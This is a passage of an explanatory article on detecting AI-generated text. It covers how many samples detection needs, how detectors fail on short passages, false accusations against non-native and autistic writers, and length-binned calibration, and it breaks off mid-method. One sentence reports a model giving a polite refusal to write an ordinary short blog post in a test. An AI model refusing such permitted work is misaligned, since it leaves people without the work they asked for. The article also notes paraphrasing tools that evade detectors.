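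A detector with n samples from the same source can count how many have the most revealing property. Suppose human samples have this property with probability p and machine samples have it with probability p + δ, and the detector calls the source a machine if more than (p + δ/2)n samples have it. If the samples are independent, the chance of each kind of error is at most e^(−nδ²/2). About 600 samples are enough to keep both error rates at or below 5% when δ is 0.1, and about 2,400 are enough when δ is 0.05.

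The theorem expresses the result in terms of AUROC. To reach an AUROC of ε, the number of samples is of the order of

(1/δ²) × log(1 / (1 − ε))

The paper describes this as the number required, but its proof shows that this many are sufficient, so the best detector might need fewer.

As in Janga and Zhan's formula, halving the difference quadruples the amount of text needed. But their formula gives the number of tokens in one passage, while the theorem gives the number of separate samples, which in the paper are sentences or, for example, posts from one social media account. If each sample is a sentence, the 600 samples needed at δ = 0.1 would fill twelve essays of fifty sentences each.

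The theorem's assumptions fit a suspected bot account better than a student's essay. The samples must be independent and must all come from one source, which rules out mixed-authorship text. The best possible detector also requires the probability of every sample in both human and machine writing, which no real detector has. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, adds that a teacher usually has one document, and with n = 1 the theorem gives no useful guarantee when δ is small.

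### What the paper's experiments support

The paper's AUROC above 0.85 for paragraphs comes from an experiment that sorted IMDb film reviews into positive and negative ones, not from a test on machine-generated text. Using word frequencies, the paper calculated that the best possible AUROC for a single word was 0.585. Ordinary classifiers given a whole review scored above 0.85 on the reviews they had trained on and above 0.8 on new ones. When the researchers randomly removed sentences from the reviews, the scores on new reviews were still above 0.7. The experiment illustrates how weak clues add up, but it is not evidence about how well anyone can detect machine-written paragraphs.

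Other experiments in the paper did compare human and machine text. One used 500 passages from each of two collections, news articles and Wikipedia paragraphs, and matching passages by GPT-2. The estimated AUROC of the best possible detector rose from 58% for single words to 97% for six-word sequences. Part of that rise may come from the method. Most six-word sequences occur only once in such a small collection, so two sets of human passages would also appear to share almost nothing.

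In another experiment, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 73% with one passage to 97% with two from the same source. If the scores followed a normal distribution, averaging two independent ones would raise an AUROC of 73% to only about 81%. Something besides the extra evidence probably helped, perhaps the way the researchers built the pairs. It is believable that a second passage improves detection, but this result is not a good guide to how much.

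### Why sentences are not independent

If a student's plain style makes one sentence of her essay resemble a machine's, it probably does the same to the next. Fifty sentences from her essay therefore provide less evidence than fifty sentences by different people, and if her style affects every sentence in exactly the same way, they provide no more evidence than one.

Language statistics also suggest that a single ρ could overstate the evidence in a long text if it is based on correlations that decay rapidly. In Janga and Zhan's simulation, each step multiplied the correlation by 0.3, leaving about six millionths of it after ten tokens. Cagnetta and colleagues found that correlations between tokens weaken only as a power law with distance, so they never disappear abruptly. The comparison is indirect, though, because Cagnetta and colleagues measured which tokens occur together, while a detector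 averages how surprising each token is given the earlier ones.

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* has a second theorem for dependent sentences. It divides a text into groups, such as the sentences on one topic, and requires more samples when the groups are larger or the dependence within them is stronger. The paper concludes that detection is still possible for any δ above 0, but the extra requirement can grow as fast as the text. For example, if groups have five sentences and a dependence of 0.3 on the theorem's scale from 0 to 1, then at δ = 0.1 the proof requires the number of sentences, n, to be at least 4.8n, which no length satisfies. The theorem therefore offers no guarantee for an ordinary essay with a weak signal, though detection may still be possible.

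Later work avoids assuming that tokens are independent. Like Fast-DetectGPT, it compares each token's surprise (how improbable the token is under the model) with the average surprise expected if the model were writing at that point. If the model wrote the text, the differences average zero whatever came before, even though the tokens depend on one another. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use this in *AdaDetectGPT* to show that a suitably scaled sum of the differences approaches a normal distribution as a machine text gets longer. They can therefore set a threshold with a known rate of missed machine text. This does not by itself give the rate of false accusations, because human writers do not choose words according to the model's probabilities.

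Radvand and colleagues prove limits on both kinds of error for a single text. Their test attributes a text to the model only if the text's average surprise is within a chosen tolerance of what the model's probabilities imply. Both limits fall exponentially with length. *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models* (2020) had already described such a fall for independent tokens, while noting that real text would be harder. But an exponential fall can still be slow. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a tolerance of 0.5, the limit on missed machine text in Radvand and colleagues' formula reaches 1% only at about 165,000 tokens. This is a worst case, and their experiments gave good results on much shorter texts.

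Their limit on false accusations also applies only to sources whose writing differs from the model's by a minimum amount. It does not protect a student who happens to write much like the model. Garland argues that this is normal in a university, where every student writes differently and the teacher does not know how any of them would write without a machine. In his example, one student in ten writes within a total variation distance of 0.05 of a model. Any detector that catches 80% of that model's texts must wrongly flag at least 7.5% of honest work on average (0.10 × (0.80 − 0.05)). The proportions are hypothetical, and a longer assignment could lower the figure by making those students easier to tell apart from the model.

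How much a writer's style matters seems to vary. Errors were nearly independent across applicants' essays in Isley and colleagues' data, but they clustered within documents in Turnitin's data. If a detector's errors cluster, adding sentences from the same essay would reduce false accusations more slowly than the formulas for independent samples imply.

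## What happens when detectors are tested on shorter text

Detectors should do worse on short text because they have fewer words to average over, but this doesn't establish how much of the weakness is unavoidable. A short passage may contain too little evidence for any detector, or it may contain enough evidence that the detector misses because its developers trained it, or chose its threshold, on longer documents. If the evidence is missing, a teacher can only ask for more text, but a developer can correct a mismatch in length by training and calibrating the detector on short passages.

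The simplest experiment is to shorten some texts and run the same detector again. This cannot fully separate the two explanations, because shortening a text removes evidence and can also create a mismatch. A detector that does well on 40-word texts is more informative, because its success shows that texts of that length can contain enough evidence.

### Cutting student essays down to 50 words

Gehring and Paaßen (2025), in *Assessing LLM Text Detection in Educational Contexts*, collected 916 essays by American school pupils, British undergraduates and users of an online essay forum. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 then edited those essays or wrote new ones on the same tasks. Most essays had about 300 words. Gehring and Paaßen cut them to at most 250, 200, 150, 100 and 50 words, always at the end of a sentence, and ran four detectors on each version. One was DetectGPT, the slower predecessor of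 Fast-DetectGPT, which makes small changes to a text and measures how far its log-probability falls. On uncut essays the four performed as follows:

| Detector | AUROC | TPR at a 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.90 | 55% |
| DetectGPT | 0.81 | 32% |
| Ghostbuster | 0.79 | 22% |
| RoBERTa, trained on student essays | 0.77 | 39% |

These figures are low partly because they appear to treat students' essays as human-written even when a model had corrected or reworded them. Both measures fell for all four detectors as the essays got shorter. Ghostbuster's performance fell the most and was already dropping considerably when essays were under 250 words. RoBERTa's fell the least and was the best on the shortest texts, although Gehring and Paaßen describe performance at that length as very limited.

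The two zero-shot detectors did worse on shorter essays, which is fairly good evidence that those essays contain less for them to use. Neither detector had learned from examples of any particular length, so a mismatch between training and test lengths cannot explain the decline. A badly placed threshold cannot explain it either, because AUROC is calculated across all thresholds. But the evidence concerns only what these two methods can measure. RoBERTa and Ghostbuster, both trained detectors, declined by very different amounts on the same essays, so the method clearly matters as well as the length.

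Gehring and Paaßen conclude that the detectors would be unreliable on students' short answers. That is probably right, but they tested shortened essays, which differ from short answers. The first 50 words of an essay usually introduce a subject, while a 50-word answer has to contain the whole argument. Gehring and Paaßen also did not retrain RoBERTa on the shortened essays, so their results don't show how much of its decline a developer could reverse.

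### Keeping the threshold set on complete documents

People who use a detector rarely choose a new threshold for each length. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, tested what happens when the threshold stays the same. They took documents from RAID, a public collection covering eight kinds of writing and eleven language models, and set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of complete human documents. They then cut a fifth of the documents, human and machine alike, to 50, 100 and 200 words. The results for two of the detectors were almost opposite:

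| Detector | TPR, complete | TPR, 50 words | FPR, complete | FPR, 50 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 72% | 32% | 1% | 1% |
| RADAR | 24% | 74% | 1% | 61% |

On shorter text, Fast-DetectGPT missed more machine texts but did not flag more human ones, probably because of how it calculates its score. If a machine text becomes four times as long, its log-probability is about four times as far above the average of the alternatives, but their standard deviation only doubles, so the score, which is the ratio of the two, doubles. Shortening a machine text therefore lowers its score towards that of human texts, which is close to 0 at any length.

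Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1 for both human and machine texts, the threshold is 2.33, and machine texts of 200 words average 3. At 50 words, machine texts would average 1.5. The share of them above the threshold would fall from 75% to 20%, while the false positive rate would stay at 1%. The measured fall was smaller but followed the same pattern. So the threshold drift described in the previous section depends on how a detector scales its score, and Fast-DetectGPT seems to largely avoid it.

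RADAR, a detector trained against a paraphrasing model, flags most human texts of 50 words. Its true positive rate at that length is more than twice Fast-DetectGPT's, so it would look like the best choice for short text if judged on that rate alone. Given 900 human and 100 machine texts of 50 words each, it would flag about 549 of the human texts and 74 of the machine ones, so 88% of its flags would be false accusations, compared with 27% for complete documents. RADAR flagged more of the short texts, and its flags were also less informative, because the gap between its true and false positive rates shrank from 23 percentage points on complete documents to 13 at 50 words.

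Shill and Nandi attribute RADAR's result to a bias related to length. Lack of evidence alone does not explain the result, because it would not tilt a detector towards "machine", and Fast-DetectGPT leaned the other way on the same documents. A higher threshold for short texts would remove most of the false flags but also some of the correct ones, and the published rates do not show how many correct flags would remain.

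Of the three detectors whose length results Shill and Nandi describe, only RADAR made false accusations that were concentrated in short text. Binoculars was stable at every length they tried. They still conclude that false accusations in general concentrate in short text.

### Why two studies disagree about Binoculars

That stability seems to contradict Janga and Zhan, who found that the false positive rate of Binoculars rose from 6.8% at 200 tokens to 29.4% at 10. The two tests differ in several ways:

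| | Janga and Zhan | Shill and Nandi |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest text | 10 tokens | 50 words, or roughly 65 tokens |
| Texts used to set the threshold | Cut to 200 tokens | Complete documents |
| Intended FPR | 5% | 1% |
| Human writing | Wikipedia, news and Amazon reviews | Eight kinds |
| Same documents at every length | No | Yes |

Text length explains part of the disagreement. Much of the rise in the false positive rate that Janga and Zhan measured came below 50 tokens, which is shorter than any text in the other test. Their rate fell slightly as text shortened from 100 to 50 tokens, the range where the two tests overlap.

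The other large increase came between 200 and 100 tokens, where the share of news in the sample also changed. Shill and Nandi cut the same documents to each length, so the mix stayed the same. Their design isolates length better, though it covers a narrower range.

The stricter threshold probably matters less. According to the averaging formula, a threshold set for a 5% false positive rate at 200 tokens would give about 17% at 65 tokens, and one set for 1% would give about 9%. The second increase is smaller in percentage points, but a test should still detect it. Setting the threshold on documents longer than 200 tokens should make the increase larger.

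The remaining difference may come from the human writing itself, because some kinds of text are more predictable than others at any length. In a collection of eight kinds, the human documents with the most machine-like scores could come mostly from one or two kinds, which would put a 1% threshold well beyond the scores of ordinary prose. Shortening ordinary documents would then spread out their scores without pushing many past the threshold. Neither study tested this explanation, but one could test it by setting a separate threshold for each kind of writing and then shortening the texts.

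The stable result does not show that Binoculars is safe for judging individual sentences. A 20-word sentence has about 27 tokens. Janga and Zhan made the only measurements near that length, and they found a false positive rate above 20%.

### Commercial detectors on passages under 50 words

The most favourable results for short text come from *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a US National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by the University of Chicago economists Jabarian and Imas. They gathered 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including Amazon and restaurant reviews, blogs, news, résumés and novels. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a counterpart of similar length to every passage.

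Even the commercial detectors made more errors on shorter kinds of writing, though the increase was small and far smaller than RADAR's. On Amazon reviews, which averaged 80 words, the false positive rate was 0.5% for Pangram, 2.4% for GPTZero and 1.7% for OriginalityAI. On restaurant reviews, which averaged 133 words, the rates were 0.8%, 1.0% and 2.2%, respectively. On résumés, which averaged 790 words, none of the three exceeded 0.2%.

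Jabarian and Imas then looked separately at the passages of fewer than 50 words, about 160 written by people and about 160 by each model. They left out OriginalityAI because it rejected some of these passages as too short. They report the results by type of writing. The overall rates below combine those results, using the number of passages each percentage implies.

| Detector | FPR, under 50 words | TPR, under 50 words |
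|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 1.2% | 98% |
| GPTZero | 2.4% | 91% |
| RoBERTa, trained on GPT-2 output | 38% | 76% |

Pangram's result is strong evidence that 50 words can be enough to detect machine text. At this length, it found nearly all the passages written by models that were then among the best available, and it wrongly flagged about one human passage in eighty. GPTZero's false positive rate was also fairly low, but it missed more machine text, including 16% of Gemini's passages and 2% of GPT-4.1's. Detection at this length therefore depends partly on which model wrote the text.

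The choice of detector also matters. The old RoBERTa detector performed poorly at every length, and its AUROC was lower on résumés (0.40 to 0.53) than on the much shorter Amazon reviews (0.63 to 0.78). Its developers had trained it on the output of the much older GPT-2, so it relied on the wrong features, a problem that longer text cannot correct.

Pangram's figures may not apply directly to a student's paragraph. The overall false positive rate is based on about two flagged passages, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 4%. Only about nine of the short passages were news, and Pangram missed two of the nine by Claude Opus 4. That is too few passages to conclude much about any one kind of writing.

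Jabarian and Imas also do not state the threshold they used for the short passages. Pangram's rate of 1.87% on short Amazon reviews equals 1.25 of the 67 reviews, so it must be an average. It probably averages over four thresholds, one for each language model. For their main results, they chose the thresholds that best separated human from machine text in the passages they were testing. If they did the same here, the rates make the detectors look somewhat better than they are. A teacher has to use one threshold without knowing which model, if any, a student used.

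The human and machine passages may also have been easier to tell apart than a student's answer and a chatbot's would be. Many of the human passages were informal, and the models did not imitate this well. A standard readability formula placed the Amazon reviews at about the seventh grade of US schooling and GPT-4.1's versions at about the thirteenth. One model's counterpart to a short blog post was a polite refusal to write it, which almost any reader could identify as a chatbot's work, however short it was. The test included no student answers, which are usually more formal than blog posts.

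Detectors were also easier to evade on short text. Passages were run through StealthGPT, a program that rewrites machine text to evade detectors. Pangram still found every rewritten novel excerpt, but it missed 2.5% to 5% of the Amazon reviews, up from at most 0.5% before the rewriting. OriginalityAI missed 2% to 4% of the rewritten novel excerpts and up to 21% of the rewritten restaurant reviews. Jabarian and Imas did not report separate results from this test for passages under 50 words, where detectors might miss more.

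### Training on short text

Developers of ChatGPT detectors have had to choose the length of their training texts from the start. In early 2023, *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?*, by Guo, Zhang and colleagues, introduced HC3, a collection of human and ChatGPT answers to the same questions. The English part has 58,546 human answers and 26,903 from ChatGPT. The researchers used HC3 to build several detectors for different situations.

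Human answers in this collection averaged 142 words and ChatGPT's averaged 198. For general-knowledge questions the averages were 35 and 132, so a detector trained on whole answers could do well on them by labeling short answers human and long ones machine-generated. It would then tend to miss short machine text and wrongly flag people who write at length. Training on separate sentences makes length a weaker clue, because a sentence does not show how long the whole answer was. On computing topics the human texts were longer, averaging 229 words to ChatGPT's 208, so a rule learned from one kind of question could fail on another.

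Later researchers matched the lengths of human and machine texts, so good results in their tests cannot come from length alone. In Jabarian and Imas's collection, the Amazon reviews averaged 80 words and GPT-4.1's versions averaged 77. Shill and Nandi cut human and machine texts to the same lengths.

*Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (Quaremba, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent method that needs far fewer resources to train a detector for a particular kind of short text. It takes the numbers that a language model computes internally at the last token, after processing the rest of the text, and reduces them to 100 values for each layer. A simple classifier, called a linear probe, learns how to weight the values in each layer, and the text's score is the average over all layers. The averaging formulas do not apply directly to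 this score because it is not an average of how surprising each token is.

Two of their tests used fairly short text. One was a sample of English social media posts. The other was the neutral rewriting task from TSM-Bench, in which a model changes as little as possible in a sentence or paragraph. The figures are AUROC:

| Detector | Social media posts | Neutral rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.79 | 0.50 |
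| Binoculars | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| RoBERTa, trained on the same kind of text | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Linear probe, trained on the same kind of text | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Linear probe, trained on other languages or tasks | 0.93 | 0.86 |

On neutral rewriting, the zero-shot detectors performed close to chance, but the probe ranked a machine text above a human one nine times in ten. The rewritten passages evidently contained information that the older methods did not use. In the four collections where Quaremba and colleagues varied the amount of training data, 10 to 100 texts were enough to bring a probe close to its best performance. A university could plausibly collect that many short answers to its own questions, although it would need many more human-written answers to measure a low false positive rate.

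The last two rows give a rough idea of how much a mismatch between training and test text lowers performance. The probe's AUROC on neutral rewriting was 0.90 with matching training and 0.86 when it had trained on other Wikipedia tasks, which mostly involve longer text. Even 0.90 was well below the 0.97 and 0.98 it reached on introductory paragraphs and summaries, so most of the shortfall remained without the mismatch. Some of that must be due to the task, because a lightly edited passage keeps most of its human wording at any length. The comparison cannot separate the effect of shorter text from that of lighter editing.

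These results provide little evidence about the risk of false accusation. Quaremba and colleagues report AUROC rather than error rates at a threshold, and each of their test sets contained about 250 human texts. A detector with a false positive rate of 1% would wrongly flag two or three of those texts, too few to distinguish it from a detector with a rate of 2%.

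## Why short human passages with similar structure are taken for machine writing

A detector may wrongly flag a short human passage because the passage has too few words to judge. It may also do so because it counts a feature that the passage shares with machine text, such as plain vocabulary or a single paragraph, as evidence of a machine. Short passages often have both problems, but adding text affects each differently.

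In the earlier example, tokens are independent and their scores average 0 in human text and 0.25 in machine text. The developer sets a threshold for each text length so that the detector flags 1% of ordinary human texts. One student writes so plainly that her tokens' scores average 0.2.

| Tokens | Ordinary human texts flagged | Machine texts flagged | The plain writer's texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
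| 25 | 1% | 14% | 9% |
| 100 | 1% | 57% | 37% |
| 400 | 1% | 99.6% | 95% |

With more text, the detector catches nearly all machine writing, but it also flags nearly everything this student writes. Real cases are rarely so extreme, because a longer text may also contain features that count in the writer's favour. Still, the example suggests how to tell the two causes of false flags apart. If false flags disappear as passages get longer, the detector probably lacked evidence. If one kind of human writing is flagged more often than another at the same length, a shared feature is probably misleading the detector. RADAR's many false flags on 50-word texts, for instance, came from more than a lack of evidence.

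### A classifier that relied on paragraph count

Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, traced a detector's mistakes to the features behind them. They used two public collections, PAN CLEF and the English part of COLING. PAN CLEF has 23,707 training texts, which are essays, news and fiction. The English part of COLING has 610,767, from sources such as Wikipedia, Reddit and scientific papers. They measured 38 features of each text, including word count, paragraph count, range of vocabulary and variation in sentence length, and an automatic procedure kept the 30 most useful for each collection.

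They then trained four standard classifiers. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, did best on COLING, with an F1 of 80. They explained its predictions with SHAP, a method that starts from the classifier's average score and estimates how far each feature raises or lowers a given text's score. If the average were 0.60 and a text scored 0.85, for instance, SHAP might attribute 0.15 of the difference to the text's paragraph count and the other 0.10 to everything else.

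Paragraph count turned out to be the most influential feature on COLING. The results for 10,000 test texts show how the classifier used it:

| | Texts | Median paragraphs | Mean words | Median words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, wrongly flagged | 2,753 | 1 | 221 | 171 |
| Human, correctly cleared | 967 | 17 | 421 | 212 |
| Machine, correctly flagged | 6,141 | 1 | 243 | 198 |
| Machine, missed | 139 | 3 | 177 | 183 |

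The classifier had learned that a text with one paragraph is probably machine-written. The typical human text it wrongly flagged had the same number of paragraphs as the typical machine text. The rule also failed on machine texts with more paragraphs, as those that escaped detection averaged 13.2 paragraphs, compared with 5.4 for those it caught. In the individual predictions that Pudasaini and colleagues examined, paragraph count contributed between 0.09 and 0.25 to the score.

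This classifier flagged 74% of the human texts, so its error rate is a poor guide to how better detectors perform. It is still a clear example of a detector learning the wrong thing. The program counted a new paragraph at every line break, and the human texts correctly identified as human averaged about 17 words per "paragraph". Many of them were probably lists, dialogue or text with a fixed line width. If so, the classifier was recognising how the human texts in this collection happened to be laid out.

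Pudasaini and colleagues also attribute the false flags to short length. The most common length of a wrongly flagged human text was 34 words, and on average these texts were about half as long as the ones the classifier cleared. The medians are much closer, at 171 words for flagged texts and 212 for cleared ones, so a minority of very long texts must account for much of the gap in the averages. Paragraph count separates the two groups far more sharply. But longer texts tend to have more paragraphs, and nobody has yet tested the effect of paragraph breaks separately by removing them from the cleared texts and counting how many the classifier then flags.

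Length also distorts the second most influential feature, which is how much a file-compression program can shrink the text. Repetitive text shrinks more, and the classifier treated that as a sign of machine writing. But a text of a dozen words hardly shrinks at all, whoever wrote it. Among correctly classified texts, the median ratio of compressed to original size was almost the same for machine texts (0.510) as for human texts (0.518).

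Cues like these do not carry over well from one collection to another. The four classifiers scored above 95 F1 on PAN CLEF, where the most influential feature was the variety of parts of speech, but between 67 and 77 on COLING.

### What cutting up a document removes

Suppose this classifier judged a 17-paragraph human report one paragraph at a time. Each piece would have a paragraph count of 1, which the classifier associates with machine writing, though the text would be unchanged. The feature that helped identify the whole report as human would then be evidence against the author in all 17 judgments.

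Cutting the report into single sentences would remove all variation in sentence length. In the COLING data, the sentence lengths within a human text had a standard deviation of 8.9 words on average, compared with 7.9 in machine texts. The gap between the longest and shortest sentence was 30 words in human texts and 25 in machine texts. A single sentence scores zero on both measures, so it is further from the human average than a typical machine text is. Pudasaini and colleagues did not test their classifier on pieces of documents, so how many more people would be accused is unknown.

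A developer can avoid this problem by training on separate paragraphs or sentences. Every training example then has a paragraph count of 1, so the detector cannot use the count to tell human from machine writing. But it also loses any useful information in the document's structure and has to rely on the words alone. A detector that reads the whole document before labelling its parts can keep that information, though it may also keep the misleading cues.

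In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) trained a detector on Czech text and ran it on 450 essays by native-speaking school pupils. It wrongly flagged 28% of them. Some of the essays contained non-breaking spaces, which look like ordinary spaces. When the researchers replaced these with ordinary spaces, the detector flagged 58%. The character did not appear in the training data, and the researchers suspect that the detector had come to associate anything rare with human writing. A teacher who copies a paragraph into a detector's text box could lose formatting of this kind without noticing.

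### Three answers to one exam question

Short exam answers contain little evidence of who wrote them, and they resemble one another. The following invented answers respond to the question "Explain why a plant wilts when the soil is dry."

- **First student:** A plant wilts when the soil is dry because its cells lose water. This causes the turgor pressure to fall. As a result, the leaves and stem can no longer stay upright.
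- **Second student:** Plants wilt in dry soil because their cells lose more water than they take in. This causes turgor pressure to drop. As a result, the stem and leaves droop.
- **Chatbot:** A plant wilts in dry soil because its cells lose water faster than the roots replace it. This causes turgor pressure to fall. As a result, the leaves and stem droop.

The first student's answer has 32 words. Eight repeat the question, and six are stock connectives ("because", "This causes", "As a result"). Another nine state facts that any correct answer needs: the cells lose water and the turgor pressure falls. The remaining nine words form the last clause, and most of its content is also determined by the biology. Her clearest personal choice is to write "can no longer stay upright" instead of "droop".

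A detector therefore has far less evidence than 32 words would suggest. That evidence could easily make human writing look machine-generated, because all three answers are single paragraphs with the same three-step pattern, and most of their words would be easy for a language model to predict. Students often write this way because their teachers taught them to.

If the detector misreads the pattern, it will probably flag both students and many of their classmates. Thirty flags on one question would look like widespread cheating, but they might all come from the same mistake.

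Hao (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, says that the boundary between human and machine text is especially unclear when a text is short and its context constrained. He calls the question of whether a single word or brief phrase is AI-generated "effectively meaningless". A three-sentence answer is a less extreme case, but much of it consists of such phrases.

For longer essays, Hao sees fixed questions as an advantage because an examiner can generate perhaps 200 machine essays on each question and look for submissions that overlap substantially with one of them. Long shared passages are reasonable grounds for suspicion in an essay, but in a short answer, honest students will overlap with the pool by accident. The first student copied nothing, yet her answer and the chatbot's share the seven words "As a result, the leaves and stem".

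### Different kinds of writing at the same length

Comparing different kinds of text at one fixed length removes length as an explanation. Janga and Zhan did this with passages of 50 tokens from Wikipedia, news and Amazon reviews. They chose one log-likelihood threshold for the whole mixture, aiming for a false positive rate of 5%, and the measured rate was 4.9%. That average hid a large difference:

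| Passages of 50 tokens | Human passages flagged | Machine passages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 13.2% | 12.3% |
| News | 0.8% | 11.9% |

The detector flagged human Wikipedia passages about 16 times as often as human news passages. It also flagged slightly more of the human Wikipedia passages than of the machine ones, so a flag on that kind of text was no evidence of machine writing. On news, it flagged machine passages about 15 times as often as human ones. The passages were the openings of longer texts, and encyclopedia articles tend to open with a standard definition or a person's dates and occupation. That probably makes the Wikipedia passages unusually predictable, though Janga and Zhan did not test this explanation.

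Training can make an even larger difference. One of the Czech detectors, which used only word frequencies, wrongly flagged 1% of texts from the published sources it had trained on (mostly newspapers and magazines), 6% of the native pupils' essays and 80% of thesis abstracts from before ChatGPT. The abstracts were only slightly shorter than the essays, averaging 283 tokens against 332, so length cannot explain much of the gap. Plagramme, a commercial detector, flagged 4% of a sample of the same abstracts. A detector with suitable training evidently does not have to mistake formal academic prose for machine writing.

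Flags on recent abstracts are harder to interpret. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* reports that Pangram flagged 14.9% of abstracts from 2023 to 2025 and GPTZero flagged 8.9%, with much higher rates outside science and engineering. The detectors might be wrongly flagging the style of those fields, or researchers in them might use AI more. Neither detector flagged any of the study's abstracts from 2013 to 2015, so AI use seems the likelier explanation for much of the rise.

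Groups of writers can also be flagged at different rates when their texts are the same length. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, ran OpenAI's old GPT-2 detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts, some from forums for autistic people and some from general forums with a similar style of post. It flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. The detector flagged shorter posts more often, and the autism forums had shorter posts, so length could have explained the gap.

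To control for length, Chambers and Kelley kept only posts of more than 300 words and cut each to exactly 300. The detector then flagged 1.7% of the posts from autism forums and 1.2% of the others, so the gap remained. Chambers and Kelley could not identify the feature responsible. Perplexity was slightly higher in the autism forum posts, which should have made them less likely to be flagged. The result suggests that autistic people's writing may be flagged more often, but posting in a forum is only a rough sign that someone is autistic, the topics differed, and few people would choose a detector from 2019 today.

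### Non-native writers

The best-known evidence of unfair false positives is *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023), a study from the first months of ChatGPT. It tested seven detectors on 91 practice essays from a Chinese educational forum, written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of them, compared with 5% of 88 essays by American eighth-graders. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 18 were flagged by all seven detectors and 89 by at least one.

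The essays that all seven detectors flagged had lower perplexity than the rest, which suggested that a limited vocabulary was making them look machine-written. To test this, Liang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more native, and the average share flagged fell from 61% to 12%. When they asked it to simplify the American essays, the share rose from 5% to 57%. This is good evidence that wording mattered, but flagging a rewritten essay is no longer clearly a mistake, because a machine has edited it. The study did not report or control the lengths of the essays, and the two groups of writers differed in age and task as well as in language.

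Verma and colleagues later ran five detectors on the same 91 essays and on two other collections by non-native writers. TOEFL 11 consists of essays from the actual test, and Lang8 comes from an online forum for language learners. The table gives false positive rates:

| Detector | 91 TOEFL essays (median 104 words) | TOEFL 11 (median 315 words) | Lang8 (median 77 words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity alone | 86.8% | 1.9% | 1.4% |
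| DetectGPT | 36.3% | 0% | 1.4% |
| Ghostbuster | 25.3% | 0.1% | 4.5% |
| GPTZero | 7.7% | 0% | 0.8% |
| RoBERTa | 3.3% | 1.9% | 1.4% |

Verma and colleagues attribute the poor results on the 91 essays "largely, though not entirely" to their length. The comparison with TOEFL 11 supports this explanation, but the Lang8 results do not. The Lang8 texts were even shorter, yet every detector except Ghostbuster flagged fewer than 2% of them. Length is an especially weak explanation for the detector that used perplexity alone, because Janga and Zhan's log-likelihood detector, which measures much the same thing, flagged fewer human texts as they got shorter when the threshold was fixed. Something about the writing in the 91 essays must have contributed.

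Learners' mistakes may explain this. Al Ali and colleagues point out that a small vocabulary makes a text more predictable, while errors in spelling and grammar make it less so. They compared 450 essays by learners of Czech with 450 by native pupils, matched by file size, and found that the learners' essays were less predictable on average. Czech has complex word endings, which give learners more chances to make errors. Posts on Lang8, a learners' forum, may also contain many errors, and the 91 essays, which came from a test-preparation site, may contain fewer, but nobody has checked.

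With length matched this way, Al Ali and colleagues found no consistent bias against learners of Czech in any of three detectors. Plagramme, the most accurate, wrongly flagged two of 100 learners' essays and one of 100 native pupils' essays. On the original English essays, whose lengths were not matched, it flagged 23% of the 91 TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. Its scores were almost unrelated to how predictable the essays were, so predictability, the usual explanation for the bias, does not seem to apply to this detector.

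The companies that sell detectors report better results. In *Turnitin's AI detector shows no statistically significant bias against English Language Learners*, Adamson divided texts by length and by the writer's language background, with up to 2,000 in each group. The difference between learners and native speakers was small and not statistically significant for texts of at least 300 words. It was larger for texts between 150 and 300 words, where the false positive rate was significantly above the company's 1% target. Longer texts may give Turnitin's detector enough other evidence to outweigh whatever misleads it about learners. The results also suggest that judging paragraphs separately could bring back a bias that is hard to see in whole essays.

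Pangram says its detector flagged none of the 91 TOEFL essays and about eight of 25,021 texts by English learners (0.032%). It also says it kept these collections out of its training data. If both claims are true, even essays of about 100 words contain enough evidence to show that a person wrote them, and flaws in the detectors caused most of the errors in 2023.

Professional editing also changes the language of a text without changing its author. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, obtained 135,389 documents by non-native writers, each in its original form and after correction by a native-speaking editor. Editing changed the length by a median of only 6.5 words in the sample they checked. The median document had 950 words, so a lack of text was not the problem.

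On documents from before ChatGPT, the false positive rates of 13 detectors ranged from 0% to 100%. Park and colleagues converted every detector's score to a common scale and used a threshold of 0.5 for all of them, so the extreme rates probably reflect that choice more than the writing. The changes after editing are more informative. Fast-DetectGPT's false positive rate rose from 25% to 32%, while that of MAGE, a trained detector, fell from 17% to 8%. More fluent English can therefore make a false accusation more or less likely, depending on the detector. The study had no native-speaking comparison group, so it cannot show whether these detectors are biased against non-native writers.

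## Setting thresholds by length and withholding a verdict

A developer who cannot remove every misleading feature from a detector can still control how often it flags human text. For example, the developer can set a separate threshold for each range of text lengths, using human texts of those lengths. This prevents the threshold drift described earlier, but usually causes the detector to miss more machine text.

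### Ranking a text among human texts of its length

Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Bounding False Positives*, brought this method, binned calibration, to text detection, and Janga and Zhan tested it on short passages. It works as follows:

1. Collect texts of known human authorship and sort them into bins by length.
2. Run the detector on every text in each bin and keep the scores.
3. Score the new text and find the bin for its length.
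4. Count the human texts in that bin that score at least as high, and convert the count into a p-value.
5. Flag the text if its p-value is no higher than the tolerated false positive rate.

If the bin holds m human texts, the p-value of a new text x is

p(x) = (1 + number of human texts in the bin that score at least as high as x) / (m + 1)

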